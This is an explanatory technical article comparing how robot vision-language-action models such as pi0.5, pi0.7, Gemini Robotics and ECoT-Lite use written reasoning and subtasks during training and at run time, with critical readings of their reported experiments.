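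Those robots contributed a small part of the training set, about 400 hours from roughly 100 homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including other kinds of robots and captioned web images. This phase represented actions as tokens. The second phase added the action expert and the coaching data.

Black and colleagues tested the model in three real homes, with ten trials per task. It consistently succeeded at jobs lasting two to five minutes, such as putting dishes in a sink. They also asked it to put a named object, one of five, into a drawer, and they placed that object farther away than the others to discourage guessing. With kinds of objects absent from the robot data, such as a funnel and safety goggles, it succeeded 94% of the time. When they left the web data out of training, success fell to 74%.

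### Training on subtasks versus generating them

Black and colleagues compared seven arrangements to find out how much the high-level step contributes. They tested each one in mock homes that were not in the training data, on four chores: putting dishes in a sink, putting an item in a drawer, putting laundry in a basket and making a bed. Each arrangement had ten trials per chore, scored by the share of steps completed. In the drawer chore, for example, the robot earned one point each for picking up the item, opening the drawer, putting the item in and closing the drawer.

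| Arrangement | Subtask data in training? | Source of subtasks at run time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full π0.5 | Yes | The model itself | Best |
| "Implicit" high level | Yes | None | Second best |
| Human expert | Yes | A person | Below full π0.5 |
| No coaching data | Yes, except coaching | The model itself | Significantly worse than full π0.5 |
| No web data | Yes | The model itself | Significantly worse than full π0.5 |
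| No high level | No | None | Significantly worse than full π0.5 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | GPT-4, given a list of common labels | Worst |

The implicit version and the version with no high level both pass the user's instruction straight to the low-level step. They differ only in that the implicit version had learned to predict subtasks, and it did much better. Full π0.5 has the same training as the implicit version and differs only in generating a subtask before acting. Generating the subtask helped, but Black and colleagues conclude that a significant portion of the benefit comes just from including subtask data in the training mixture.

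A likely reason is that both steps share a network. To predict "pick up the pillow" from an unmade bed and the words "clean the bedroom", the network has to encode in its activations what needs doing next. The action expert has access to those activations whether or not the network outputs the phrase.

The result may not extend to harder instructions. All four chores were in the training data, and only the rooms and objects were new. A request for everything yellowish needs much more interpretation than "Place the dishes in the sink," and π0 did badly on such requests without commands. Nobody has tested the implicit arrangement on Hi Robot's requests, so it is still uncertain how much generating a command helps there.

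Black and colleagues also call high-level inference critical for the dish and drawer chores, because performance dropped sharply in the version with no high level. That version was trained without subtask data and also ran without subtasks, so either omission could explain the drop. The finding on web data is also less certain than the table suggests, because removing those data made no significant difference in a separate comparison on the same four chores.

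π0.5 performed worse with subtasks from GPT-4 than with no subtasks. A high-level step evidently helps only if its commands suit the robot, and π0.5 must have followed GPT-4's commands closely enough for the bad ones to hurt its performance.

Full π0.5 did better than the human expert, who was meant to provide an upper bound, as in Hi Robot. The expert's reaction time may have hurt performance. The model had also learned from many examples which phrases its own low-level step carries out well, and when to use them. On routine chores, that may help more than a person's better understanding of the scene.

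### Late commands and missing detail

With a one-second timer, Hi Robot's command can be out of date for up to a second after the situation changes, or half a second on average, plus the time to generate the next one. This delay is a noticeable part of a skill that lasts one to three seconds. The instruction accuracy score doesn't capture it, because the score is based on how well each command fits the scene when the VLM produced it. Shi and colleagues recorded the opposite error in GPT-4o, which sometimes switched to the next task too early.

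A short phrase also leaves out details. "Open the fridge door" does not specify how the arm should grip the handle. The low-level step must determine this from the images and its training, and if the grip is bad, repeating the phrase adds no information. π0.5's design makes the problem worse for instructions with conditions. If someone asks the robot to clear the table but be careful with the old glass, and the subtask is "pick up the glass", the low-level step receives no instruction to be careful.

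### What changed in π0.7

Physical Intelligence kept subtask prediction in its later models. π∗0.6, from November 2025, generates a subtask before acting. π0.7, from April 2026, is the most recent model the company has described in detail. Since October 2026, the company has let outside developers fine-tune its latest models through a cloud service, according to its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026).

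In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues changed the low-level step so that it now receives the overall task as well as the subtask, for example "Task: peel vegetables. Subtask: pick up the peeler." In the notation used for π0.5, the action factor becomes π(a | o, ℓ, ℓ̂), omitting π0.7's other new inputs. A condition in the task instruction, such as "be careful with the old glass", can now influence the action directly. But because the policy receives the whole instruction, it could also follow the task and neglect the subtask. The developers sometimes left the subtask out during training so that the model could also act without one.

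In π0.7, the subtasks again come from a separate high-level policy with the same architecture, as they did in Hi Robot. Google's Gemini Robotics also uses two models. π0.7's high-level policy receives a list of the subtasks it has already given, which π0.5 lacked when it kept reopening the drawer. The low-level step also receives up to six earlier frames from each camera, one second apart.

Ai and colleagues added subgoal images to supply the detail that a phrase leaves out. A 14-billion-parameter image generator uses the current camera images and the subtask to produce pictures of what the cameras should show when the subtask is finished. For "open the fridge door", such a picture could show the gripper on the handle and the door ajar. The generator makes new pictures whenever the subtask changes, or after four seconds if it hasn't. The generator and the high-level policy both run in parallel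 with the low-level step, so the arm doesn't have to wait for either.

The subgoal images helped most when the instruction conflicted with patterns in the training data. The robot's recordings included moving food from a fridge to a microwave but never the reverse. When Ai and colleagues asked for the reverse, the subgoal images were critical to success. They also raised the success rate on indirect instructions such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate". In both cases the image generator used the same subtask phrase, so the improvement came from turning that phrase into a more specific image.

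π0.7 also extends the coaching that supplied some of π0.5's labels. The developers had collected no demonstrations of cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer. As Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) recounts, the robot made a few false starts when given the whole task in one sentence, and completed only part of it. It did much better when a person coached it with commands like these:

1. "grasp the handle of the air fryer with the left hand"
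2. "open the air fryer with the left hand"
3. "pick up the sweet potato with the right hand"
4. "put the sweet potato into the air fryer"
5. "close the air fryer"

The developers then trained the high-level policy on the coaching sessions. Ai and colleagues found that, across five new tasks, the trained robot made roughly as much progress on its own as it had with live coaching. None of the tasks required anyone to teleoperate the arms.

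π0.5 did very poorly when people coached it through new appliance tasks in the same way, as did its successor π0.6. Ai and colleagues attribute this to a weaker ability to follow language. Hi Robot's errors came mostly from choosing the wrong command, on tasks whose individual steps π0 had already learned. With an unfamiliar appliance, the earlier models failed even when a person chose the commands, so a better high-level step could not have rescued them.

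## Gemini Robotics: thinking in words inside a company's robot models

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics combines a command hierarchy like Hi Robot's with a written trace like ECoT's. One model turns the user's request into a series of instructions. A second model, the VLA that moves the robot, can generate more text before it acts. Google calls this "thinking" and describes it most fully in a technical report, *Gemini Robotics 1.5* by Abdolmaleki, Abeyruwan and colleagues (2025). Two more generations followed in 2026, but Google's announcements of them contain much less about what the VLA writes.

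### Who writes what

The upper model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, is a VLM ("ER" stands for embodied reasoning). It handles the conversation with the user, searches the web if necessary, makes the plan and passes one instruction at a time to the VLA. It also checks the camera images to determine whether the robot has finished an instruction before sending the next one. Shi and colleagues had considered this kind of check for Hi Robot but settled on a one-second timer. The lower model, Gemini Robotics 1.5, is the VLA. It outputs movements as continuous numbers, and also outputs text if its thinking mode is on.

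Abdolmaleki and colleagues illustrate the division with the request "Pack the suitcase for a trip to London". With the user's permission, the ER model looks up the travel itinerary and the weather forecast and decides which clothes to pack. From there the text becomes more and more specific:

| Text | Written by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| "pack the rain jacket into the luggage" | ER model | One item |
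| "pick up the rain jacket from the wardrobe" | VLA | A few seconds of movement |
| "move the gripper to the left" | VLA, optionally | One simple motion |

The VLA can act on "pick up the rain jacket" directly or first break it down in writing into simple motions. It adds the text it writes to its context, so its actions depend on that text as well as on the images and the instruction. The π0.5 model also generates its own subtasks, but it has no separate planner above it. Abdolmaleki and colleagues don't state how often the VLA writes a new trace or how much this slows the robot.

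### A humanoid packs a bag

In one recorded run, Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo packs objects into a white bag with thinking turned on. Each thinking trace consists of a "next step", which corresponds to ECoT's SUBTASK field, and a "motion description", which corresponds to its MOVE field. The traces from this run contain no plan for the whole task, no object bounding boxes and no pixel positions.

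The next step is initially to pick up a yellow tennis ball with the left hand, and the motion description begins "left arm moves forward". Once the hand has closed on the ball, the next step changes to putting the ball in the bag. The VLA makes this switch without a separate program to detect that the grasp has succeeded. The robot then tries to pick up a purple water bottle with its right hand, but the bottle slips and lands near the left hand. In the following trace, the next step is to pick up the bottle with the left hand, and the robot begins a second attempt.

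Apollo's motion descriptions can each run to several lines because they cover both arms, the hands and wrists, the head and the torso, whereas ECoT's MOVE phrases describe one arm. Abdolmaleki and colleagues don't explain where the training labels came from, but the descriptions' very regular wording ("slightly left, slightly up") suggests that a program generated the labels from recorded motion, as ECoT's pipeline did. If so, a match between text and movement in a run like this one is weak evidence that the robot follows its text, as it was for ECoT.

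### The same VLA with thinking on and off

To measure the effect of the traces, Abdolmaleki and colleagues ran the VLA without a planner, both with thinking on and with it off. They used real robots and alternated between the two versions on each one, so that differences between robots or in lighting would not favor either version.

The benchmark has 31 multi-step tasks: eight for ALOHA, a two-armed tabletop robot; nine for a pair of Franka arms; and 14 for Apollo. Most instructions list the steps, such as opening the middle drawer, then the left one, then the right one. A few give only a goal, such as "pack all the gifts". Each attempt gets a progress score between 0 and 1. When the instruction is to put a Rubik's cube in the bag and then a pair of white socks, the robot scores 0.60 for packing the cube, 0.75 if it also picks up the socks, 0.90 if it packs both in order, and 1.00 if it also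 leaves everything else out of the bag. If it packs both in the wrong order, it scores 0.30.

Thinking raised the progress score. The report's text calls the improvement "sizable" without giving a figure, and a bar chart shows the scores. Because the rubric heavily penalizes the wrong order, part of the improvement may come from keeping track of a list already in the instruction, which a line naming the next step should help with. Keeping track of a list is a simpler ability than working out what "pack all the gifts" requires.

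Both versions are the same trained network, so the improvement must come from generating the trace at run time. Google's comparison tests run-time text more cleanly than many others, but it can't measure the effect of training on such text, which was large in π0.5, because it includes no VLA that never learned to write traces. Abdolmaleki and colleagues also don't say how many training examples lacked a trace. If few examples of the longer tasks lacked one, turning thinking off would put the VLA in an unfamiliar situation, and the comparison would exaggerate the value of thinking.

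They attribute the improvement to the trace splitting a hard problem into two easier ones. The VLA first turns the images and a long instruction into a short command, which draws on what the underlying VLM already does well, and then turns that command into movement. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. For example, the improvement could come from the extra computation the network gets by generating any text before it acts. A control with irrelevant text of the same length would have tested that.

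When Google DeepMind (2025) announced the model, it also claimed that thinking helps the VLA generalize to new tasks and cope with changes in its environment. The on/off comparison covers only the multi-step tasks. The report also includes many generalization tests, but these don't isolate the effect of thinking, because they compare the VLA with Google's older models and with versions that had less varied robot data or a different training method.

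### What the planner adds

A separate experiment used eight longer tasks, four on ALOHA and four on the Franka arms. Abdolmaleki and colleagues compared three setups: the VLA alone with thinking on, the VLA directed by ER 1.5, and the VLA directed by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model from Google. For the Franka arms, they first gave the VLA extra training to improve its success on long tasks.

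The VLA alone reached a progress score of 44% at best. With ER 1.5 as the planner, scores were often close to 80%. Abdolmaleki and colleagues attribute this to the VLA's weaker planning and understanding of the world, since it is a smaller model optimized mainly for movement. But the tasks also favored the planner in other ways. Three of them required a web search, which the planner handles in this system. One was sorting trash, which requires looking up the local recycling rules, according to Google's *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5*. Two others, such as swapping a can of sardines and a yellow bottle, required the robot to remember where things had been.

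The contrast between the two planners is more informative, because both directed the same VLA:

| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner | ER 1.5 as planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ending a subtask too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| VLA fails to carry out the subtask | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Planning errors account for 16.5 of the 22.5 percentage points between the totals. On the more complex tasks, the system with ER 1.5 made nearly twice as much progress. GPT-4o had similarly fallen short of Hi Robot's specially trained planner. The VLA also failed less often, although both systems used the same one, which could be due to clearer instructions or chance.

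These results don't show how much the VLA's own traces help when it works under a good planner. The report doesn't state whether the VLA's thinking was on in the two setups with a planner, and it has no results on these eight tasks for the VLA alone with thinking off. If a planner sends short, clear instructions, the VLA's own "next step" lines might be largely redundant. Testing this would require switching the VLA's thinking on and off under the same planner.

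ER 1.5 also thinks before it answers, and Google does give figures for the effect of this thinking. On 15 benchmarks that involve answering questions about images and videos or pointing at objects, its weighted average was 59.6 with thinking and 53.7 without. Thinking raised the score on 13 of them and lowered it on the other two, most clearly on BLINK, a test of image understanding, where it fell from 65.2 to 57.8. No robot moves in these tests, so they measure how well the planner understands a scene and not whether its instructions work.

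Thinking also takes time, and a planner that has to notice when a step is finished must do so quickly. Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested this by running models on recorded robot attempts at five frames per second and counting each answer only from the moment the model would have delivered it. Models often took so long that their answers were out of date by then.

### ER 2: planning while the robot moves

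Google released the planner ER 2 on July 30, 2026, after an intermediate version, ER 1.6. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) say it can plan the next step while the robot is still carrying out the current one. Developers stream video, audio or text into the model, which sends commands to a VLA or other robot software. According to Hansen and Xu, this eliminates "stop-and-think" pauses.

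A slow planner can cause problems even if the arm doesn't pause. The arm keeps following the old instruction until the new one arrives, and the old one may no longer fit the scene. Hi Robot's arm had the same problem between commands. Hansen and Xu refer to "sub-second latency" but don't publish the time from a change in the scene to a new instruction, which would be the relevant figure.

Hansen and Xu do give figures for progress tracking. In one test, ER 2 assigned each frame of a video to one of five levels of completion, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and was right 57.4% of the time. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time if the levels were equally common. They report that ER 2 beat earlier and competing models, but don't say how many of its errors were off by just one level. Such errors would often be harmless.

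In another test, ER 2 had to find the moment when something happens in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee into a cup. It was 91.3% accurate, and the moments it chose were off by 0.96 seconds on average. The 0.96 seconds measures the error in locating the event, not the model's response time. An error of that size could cause a robot to spill coffee, though it would hardly matter when folding shirts.

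Hansen and Xu also compared ER 2 with its predecessor, ER 1.6, when each directed a VLA on a real robot, a VLA in simulation, or a person who controlled the robot remotely. ER 2 did better in all three settings. The human-operator setting is particularly useful because it largely removes the VLA's failures and shows how good the planner's instructions are.

### What Google discloses about the newer VLAs

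On the same day, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced the new VLA, which can control a whole humanoid, including its legs. Parada writes that the VLA enables robots to "reason through every movement", but doesn't explain whether it still writes a next step and a motion description, or what else the reasoning might consist of. The announcement doesn't compare results with thinking on and off or report how much delay thinking adds. Parada attributes planning and progress tracking to ER 2.

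Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed on November 10, 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it Google's most capable VLA and names dexterity, reliability and safety as the improvements. Google DeepMind writes on the model's page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, that it lets robots "think and then interact" with the world and that it uses reasoning to adapt its behavior. The page doesn't specify whether this reasoning is user-readable text, how long it takes, or how the VLA tracks its progress. The description fits written traces like Apollo's and latent reasoning, kept in internal vectors, equally well.

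### The claim of transparency

Abdolmaleki and colleagues argue that written thinking makes the robot easier to interpret. They say people can read the traces to see what the robot plans to do and predict its next steps, which increases trust and safety. They describe their evidence as qualitative, and the Apollo run is their main example. They didn't measure how often the robot's movements matched its traces, or test whether people who read the traces predict the robot's behavior better than people who only watch it.

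They also didn't test causal dependence by editing a trace, and the closest they came was the on/off comparison. It shows that generating a trace affects how well the robot does, so the text is more than a caption for movements the network would have made anyway, but it doesn't show that the particular words matter. When the bottle landed near Apollo's left hand, the trace mentioned the left hand and the left arm moved, but the position of the bottle in the image could have caused both. Changing "left" to "right" in the trace at that moment would have been more informative than the whole undisturbed run.

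Google's product page for the 2.5 generation, also titled *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, goes further and advertises that the robot "can explain its approach while performing an action". It doesn't identify which model produces the explanation. In Gemini Robotics 2, the ER model communicated with people. If it still does, the explanation comes from a different network than the one that moves the arm. Such an explanation could accurately report which instruction the planner sent and why, which would help a user who wonders why the robot is reaching for the sardines. But if the VLA then grasped the can badly, the planner would have to infer the reason from the camera images, as a person watching would.

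## ECoT-Lite: training on reasoning and leaving it out at run time

Google's on/off comparison did not show how much the VLA had gained just from learning to write traces. To measure this, Chen and colleagues trained several policies on the same demonstrations, varied how the reasoning text entered the training, and included one policy that never received any. They reported the results in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, presented at the 2025 Conference on Robot Learning. Four of the seven researchers had worked on ECoT. The team wanted to know why reasoning helps, and whether a policy could keep the benefit without generating text before each action. They call the resulting training recipes ECoT-Lite.

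### Three possible reasons why reasoning helps

Learning to generate reasoning may improve the network's internal representations, the vectors in which it encodes an image and an instruction, as learning to predict subtasks probably did in π0.5. If this is the main benefit of reasoning, the trained policy should do nearly as well when it outputs an action without reasoning first.

Reasoning may instead make the learning itself easier. Mapping an image to seven action tokens is hard to learn, and a network may memorize the demonstrations instead. Since it is much easier to map "move left and up" to the same tokens, a network that receives this text during training could learn that step first and build up to the harder one. In that case, supplying the text during training should help even if the policy never learns to generate it.

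The remaining possible explanation is that reasoning helps by adding computation. A transformer runs every token through all its layers, so a policy with a 250-token trace does far more computation per action than one without a trace. If the extra computation explains the benefit, meaningless tokens should help too. Some experiments have found that such tokens do help language models.

### The training recipes

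Each ECoT training example contains an observation and instruction o, a trace z and an action a. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

−log π(z | o) − log π(a | o, z)

where the left-hand term falls as the network gets better at predicting the trace, and the right-hand term falls as it gets better at predicting the action that follows the trace. The ECoT-Lite recipes separate these terms, drop one of them or replace the text.

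Reasoning pre-training has two phases. Chen and colleagues first deleted the action tokens from every example and trained the network on −log π(z | o) alone. They then continued with ordinary robot training on −log π(a | o), without reasoning text. In simulation, the first phase lasted 100,000 training steps and the second lasted 200,000.

Co-training mixes the same two losses from the start. Each example in a batch trains the network on either reasoning or action, with equal probability. Chen and colleagues doubled the batch size so that the network would still train on as much reasoning and action data as the ECoT policy did.

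Reasoning dropout keeps the trace and action in one sequence but removes a random part of the trace. For each labeled example, the software picks a number from zero to the number of reasoning fields, all equally likely, and removes that many fields. The network learns to generate the remaining fields, followed by the action. If there are seven fields, about one labeled example in eight has no trace, so the network also learns to act directly. At run time, developers can make it do so by starting its output with "ACTION:". If they start the output with the opening of the reasoning instead, it behaves like ECoT.

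Scaffolding is identical except that the loss excludes the reasoning tokens. The network receives the shortened trace as input and learns to use it to predict the action, but never learns to generate it.

To test the computation hypothesis, Chen and colleagues replaced the trace during training with 50 to 350 copies of the period token ("."), which they call "thinking tokens", and again computed no loss on them. At run time they added a fixed number of these tokens (100, 200 or 300) before the action.

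| Recipe | Learns to generate reasoning? | Action can use the reasoning text in training? | Text before the action at run time | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes, in an earlier phase | No | None | Representations |
| Co-training | Yes | No | None | Representations |
| Dropout | Yes | Yes, if not removed | None, or a full trace | Representations |
| Scaffolding | No | Yes, if not removed | None | Easier learning |
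| Thinking tokens | No | There is none | Periods | Computation |

### 121,500 trials in simulation

The simulated tests used LIBERO-90 and MiniVLA, a smaller relative of OpenVLA with 1 billion parameters. The simulator supplied exact object bounding boxes and gripper positions for the training labels, and language models wrote the plans and reasons. Chen and colleagues tested the standard tasks, a version in which objects started outside their usual areas, and a third version that also added one or two unrelated objects. They ran each of nine policies 50 times on every task in each version, for a total of 121,500 trials.

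| Policy | Standard | Objects moved | Moved, plus extra objects | Average | Change from standard VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ECoT | 90.8% | 70.8% | 68.2% | 76.6% | +9.2 |
| Dropout, no text at run time | 89.4% | 70.8% | 69.1% | 76.4% | +9.0 |
| Pre-training | 87.1% | 67.6% | 63.9% | 72.8% | +5.4 |
| Scaffolding | 84.1% | 65.4% | 61.3% | 70.3% | +2.9 |
| Co-training | 84.2% | 63.1% | 60.5% | 69.3% | +1.9 |
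| Standard VLA | 82.0% | 61.4% | 58.9% | 67.4% | – |
| Thinking tokens (mean of three) | 79.4% | 57.4% | 54.1% | 63.7% | −3.8 |

The dropout policy did as well as full ECoT without generating any reasoning at run time. With 13,500 trials per policy, random variation across trials shifts each average by only about 0.4 points, though this figure doesn't include variation from retraining with the same recipe.

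Dropout is six points better than scaffolding, which differs only in that the network doesn't learn to write the reasoning. Dropout is also seven points better than co-training, which teaches the network to write the reasoning but doesn't let it use that text to predict actions during training. Learning to write the reasoning and using it to predict actions each help little on their own. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to generate reasoning improves the network's representations, and that attending to the reasoning helps the network use them for action.

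Chen and colleagues expected a smaller gap between pre-training and co-training, which use the same data. They suspect that a co-trained network learns reasoning and action with largely separate parameters, and that by the time it represents the scene well, it has already settled on a poor way of getting from image to action. In their account, a pre-trained network devotes all its parameters to reasoning first, so action training has to start from those parameters. They didn't examine the networks' parameters or how they changed during training. Pre-training's 100,000 extra training steps are unlikely to explain its lead, because some policies did almost as well with half the usual number.

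The thinking tokens lowered success at all three lengths, which counts against extra computation as the main benefit. But a network can store an intermediate result in a word it writes and then build on it, which it can't do with a row of identical periods. In complexity theory, filler tokens keep a transformer within TC⁰, roughly the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve, whereas a suitable written chain of steps can take it into NC¹, which theorists believe is larger. Chen and colleagues point out this difference. Their test therefore rules out a benefit from more parallel computation in a 1-billion-parameter model, but not a benefit from working step by step.

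### 444 trials on a real arm

Chen and colleagues then tested the two best recipes on a physical WidowX arm, using the 7-billion-parameter OpenVLA and the BridgeData V2 recordings. Each policy had 111 trials. The results for ECoT and the standard VLA are identical on every task to those in the 2026 comparison of ECoT with steerable policies, so the two papers evidently report the same trials for these policies and are not independent evidence.

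| Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full ECoT | 77.5% |
| Pre-training | 69.4% |
| Dropout, no text at run time | 60.4% |
| Standard VLA | 50.5% |

The "dropout" policy is the original ECoT model from 2024. Many of the Bridge recordings lack reasoning labels, so the model had accidentally learned to act without a reasoning trace. Chen and colleagues ran it with its reasoning off. The top row and the dropout row therefore show the same network with and without reasoning, and generating the text raised its success by 17 points, which is too much to put down to chance. With reasoning off, the model still led the standard VLA by ten points, but that lead could be chance. So could the nine-point difference between pre-training and dropout, on which Chen and colleagues base their advice to prefer pre-training for varied tasks.

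With reasoning off, most of the network's failures came from picking up the wrong object or hitting an obstacle. When the target stood on a raised platform, the network succeeded in 25% of trials without reasoning and 58.3% with it. When it had to reach for ketchup, a wrench or a mallet, it succeeded in 22.2% without reasoning and 66.7% with it. On tasks whose instructions used "left" and "right", it did equally well overall with reasoning on and off.

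Chen and colleagues say the results on LIBERO differ because that benchmark is narrow. It has 90 tasks, every test instruction also appears in training, and the plan for a given task hardly varies. A network can memorize such reasoning and no longer needs to write it out. Bridge has thousands of tasks and more varied scenes. The left-right result fits this explanation, because many Bridge instructions contain "left" or "right" and the network had many chances to learn those words.

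No experiment tested this explanation directly. A direct test would train the same model on more and less varied reasoning while keeping everything else fixed. The LIBERO and Bridge experiments also differed in model size, label accuracy, the number of actions per output, and how the dropout policy came to see examples without traces. The real-arm experiments did not include the co-training, scaffolding or thinking-token recipes.

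The size of the 17-point effect also depends on how the network was trained. In most labeled examples, ECoT's action tokens followed a trace, so the network learned to rely on the text and then had to act without it. The pre-trained policy never had text to rely on, and it came within eight points of full ECoT. Full ECoT succeeded nine more times than the pre-trained policy, and six of those nine successes came from one task, reaching for ketchup, a wrench or a mallet, which the pre-trained policy always failed.

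### Hybrid Training: one network, three modes

Mazzaglia, Sancaktar and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Training for Vision-Language-Action Models*, reached a similar conclusion at Qualcomm with a recipe that drops the whole trace or none of it. A short marker in the prompt tells the network which of three things to do. In "act" mode it outputs the action directly. In "think" mode it first writes a thought, which consists of the current subtask and a direction of motion. In "follow" mode it receives a thought from outside, without the user's instruction, and outputs the matching action. If x is the image, l the instruction, τ the thought and a the action, the losses are

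- act: −log p(a | x, l)
- think: −log p(τ | x, l) − log p(a | x, l, τ)
- follow: −log p(a | x, τ)

The full objective is a weighted sum of these, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. In practice, the weights are sampling probabilities. Half of the training examples train the network to think and act, a quarter to act alone and a quarter to follow. Including every example in all three forms in the same batch would repeat the same thoughts and actions, making the batch less varied.

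Mazzaglia and colleagues tested the recipe in ClevrSkills, a simulator in which an arm with a suction gripper places and stacks simple objects. They used a 3-billion-parameter model and 300 to 3,000 demonstrations. In act mode, the hybrid policy beat a standard VLA at every amount of data, and generally beat policies they had trained in the style of ECoT and Hi Robot. With 3,000 demonstrations, it led the standard VLA by about nine points on the hardest tasks and three or four on the others.

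On three of the most complex tasks, success was similar whether or not the policy wrote out its reasoning before acting. But success rose when a program with access to the simulator's exact state supplied the reasoning about arm movements, so the text must have influenced what the policy did. The program added correct information from outside, whereas the policy's own reasoning comes from the same image as its actions and contains nothing the network couldn't already work out.

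Hybrid Training raised the average success rate on the four standard LIBERO suites from 92.1% to 93.7% when starting from a general VLM, with most of the gain on the Goal and Long suites. It made no difference when starting from OpenVLA, which had already been trained on data from many robots, so reasoning text may partly make up for missing robot data. On a real arm with only 320 demonstrations, the hybrid policy in act mode succeeded in 63% of trials, compared with 41% for OpenVLA. The size of that gap is uncertain because each policy had only about 50 trials, and think mode was not tested on the real arm.

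### When the text matters at run time

For some policies and tasks, there is good evidence that reasoning text is only a training signal, as these results and π0.5's version without generated subtasks suggest. The best-controlled evidence comes from Lu, You and colleagues (2026), in *TacitVLA*. They note that Chen and colleagues' comparison changed the mixture of training examples along with the use of reasoning. In their own experiment, at NVIDIA, they kept the data and training sequence fixed and changed only whether the action expert could attend to the VLM's text or a mask hid it. A third policy had the same architecture but was trained without reasoning.

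| Test | No reasoning in training | Action uses the text | Text hidden from the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus, success | 67.6% | 73.5% | 72.9% |
| Simulated driving, scene score | 46.4% | 52.3% | 52.5% |
| RoboMME, four counting tasks, success | 79.0% | 86.7% | 89.5% |
| RMBench, Press Button, success | 7.7% | 73.3% | 74.3% |

Hiding the text barely reduced performance. The driving model was trained on data covering 3.8 million driving events, so a narrow benchmark can't fully explain its result. The result also seems to conflict with the weak performance of co-training in ECoT-Lite, where the action couldn't use the text either. The difference may be that the VLM in *TacitVLA* also learned to predict a tokenized copy of the actions after the reasoning. Part of the network therefore learned to connect text to movement, even though the action expert never received the text.

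Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* by moving the reasoning after the action. They trained two versions of OpenVLA on the LIBERO-90 reasoning from ECoT-Lite. The success rate was 67.1% with the reasoning before the action and 69.2% with it after. An action can't depend on words that come later, so any benefit in the second case has to come from training. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the figure for OpenVLA without reasoning, 62.0%, comes from an earlier project.

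A policy can learn from reasoning text without reading or writing it. In *Reasoning Without Inference Cost*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a policy so that its internal vectors for each phase of a movement resembled the vectors of a sentence explaining that phase. This raised success on a simulated bottle-adjusting task from 79% to 90%. Success fell below the 79% baseline when the policy was given the same sentences as input (71%) or trained to predict them (74%). The study was small, with human demonstrations of a single task and 100 trials per result, but it suggests that training a policy to predict reasoning text is not always a good way for it to learn from that text.

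Other results limit the inference. On Press Button, the robot has to press a button a given number of times, and the current image doesn't show how many presses it has made. Lu and colleagues' policies keep a written list of past subtasks and receive it as input at every later step. Without the list, the robot almost always failed. The masked policy doesn't need the newest entry for its current action, so it can write that entry while the arm is moving, but it still has to write it. The text serves as memory at run time, and training on reasoning can't replace that unless the policy has some other record of the past.

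Unfamiliar tasks are another weak point. In *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning*, Ganai, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran 468 trials on a real WidowX robot without generating reasoning at run time. On familiar tasks, training on all the reasoning fields raised success from 62% to 90%. With unfamiliar target objects, the policy succeeded in 36% of trials, against 44% for a policy trained without reasoning, a difference small enough to be chance. When Ganai and colleagues trained a policy on only the parts of each trace that helped to predict the demonstrated action, it succeeded in 74% of trials with unfamiliar targets, also without generating text. The content of the full traces was therefore at least part of the problem. Sun and colleagues later included reasoning dropout in the training of their own policy, ERVLA.

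Model size could matter in either direction. A small network may need to write its reasoning down because it has too little capacity to absorb it, or it may write reasoning too poor to help. *CoTinyVLA* (2026) supports the first possibility. It describes a policy with fewer than 1 billion parameters that writes a plan once per episode, and an empty or contradictory plan lowered the policy's success by 40 to 45 points. Yet the somewhat larger MiniVLA did not need the text on LIBERO-90, while the 7-billion-parameter OpenVLA did better with text on Bridge. Lin and colleagues held the architecture fixed in a driving task and varied how much relevant training the model had received. Writing reasoning before the decision improved the least trained version's results by about five points and worsened those of the two better trained versions by a little over one point each. The amount and variety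 of training seem to matter at least as much as the number of parameters.

Deleting the text from a finished policy is also a different test from training a policy to work without it. *CoTinyVLA*'s large drop shows that its actions depend on the plan, but part of the drop may come from the unfamiliarity of acting without one. The same may be true of Google's on/off comparison. Other policies tolerate having their text deleted. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) introduced a policy and argues that imitating written reasoning can't guarantee that the text will influence the action. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that emptying that policy's reasoning changed its success on LIBERO from 93.0% to 92.7%.

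None of these tests includes a task that needs several steps of deduction. Stacking four blocks takes many movements, but the image shows at each point which block comes next. A robot would need such deduction if it were told which of five cups a ball is under, given a list of thirty swaps between the cups, and asked to find the ball. A policy that writes text before acting could record the ball's position after each swap and read it back. A policy that acts at once has to work through all thirty swaps in a fixed number of layers. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, as theorists believe, no amount of training will let it track the ball beyond a certain number of swaps. Mazzaglia and colleagues expect text at run time to help with tasks that need memory or advanced reasoning, and say that such tasks are still rare in robotics research.

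## ERVLA: nearly a million labeled trajectories and which kinds of reasoning help

Most of the ECoT-Lite experiments added or removed the whole reasoning trace, so they don't show which of its fields a policy should learn. In June 2026, Sun and colleagues at Xiaomi Robotics, Tsinghua University and elsewhere (not the group behind *EMMA-X*) published a test of each field on its own. They also built what they describe as the largest collection of robot recordings with reasoning labels so far, and used it to train ERVLA, a policy that learns from written reasoning but normally acts without writing any.

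### Eight fields for 226 million samples

The corpus contains 978,743 trajectories (recordings of one task from start to finish), totaling 2,592.5 hours and 226.3 million labeled samples, compared with about 2.5 million for ECoT. The recordings come from five public datasets, but AgiBot World, which includes two-armed robots, supplies 91% of the samples. Sun and colleagues drew only about half of the training examples from it to keep it from dominating the others.

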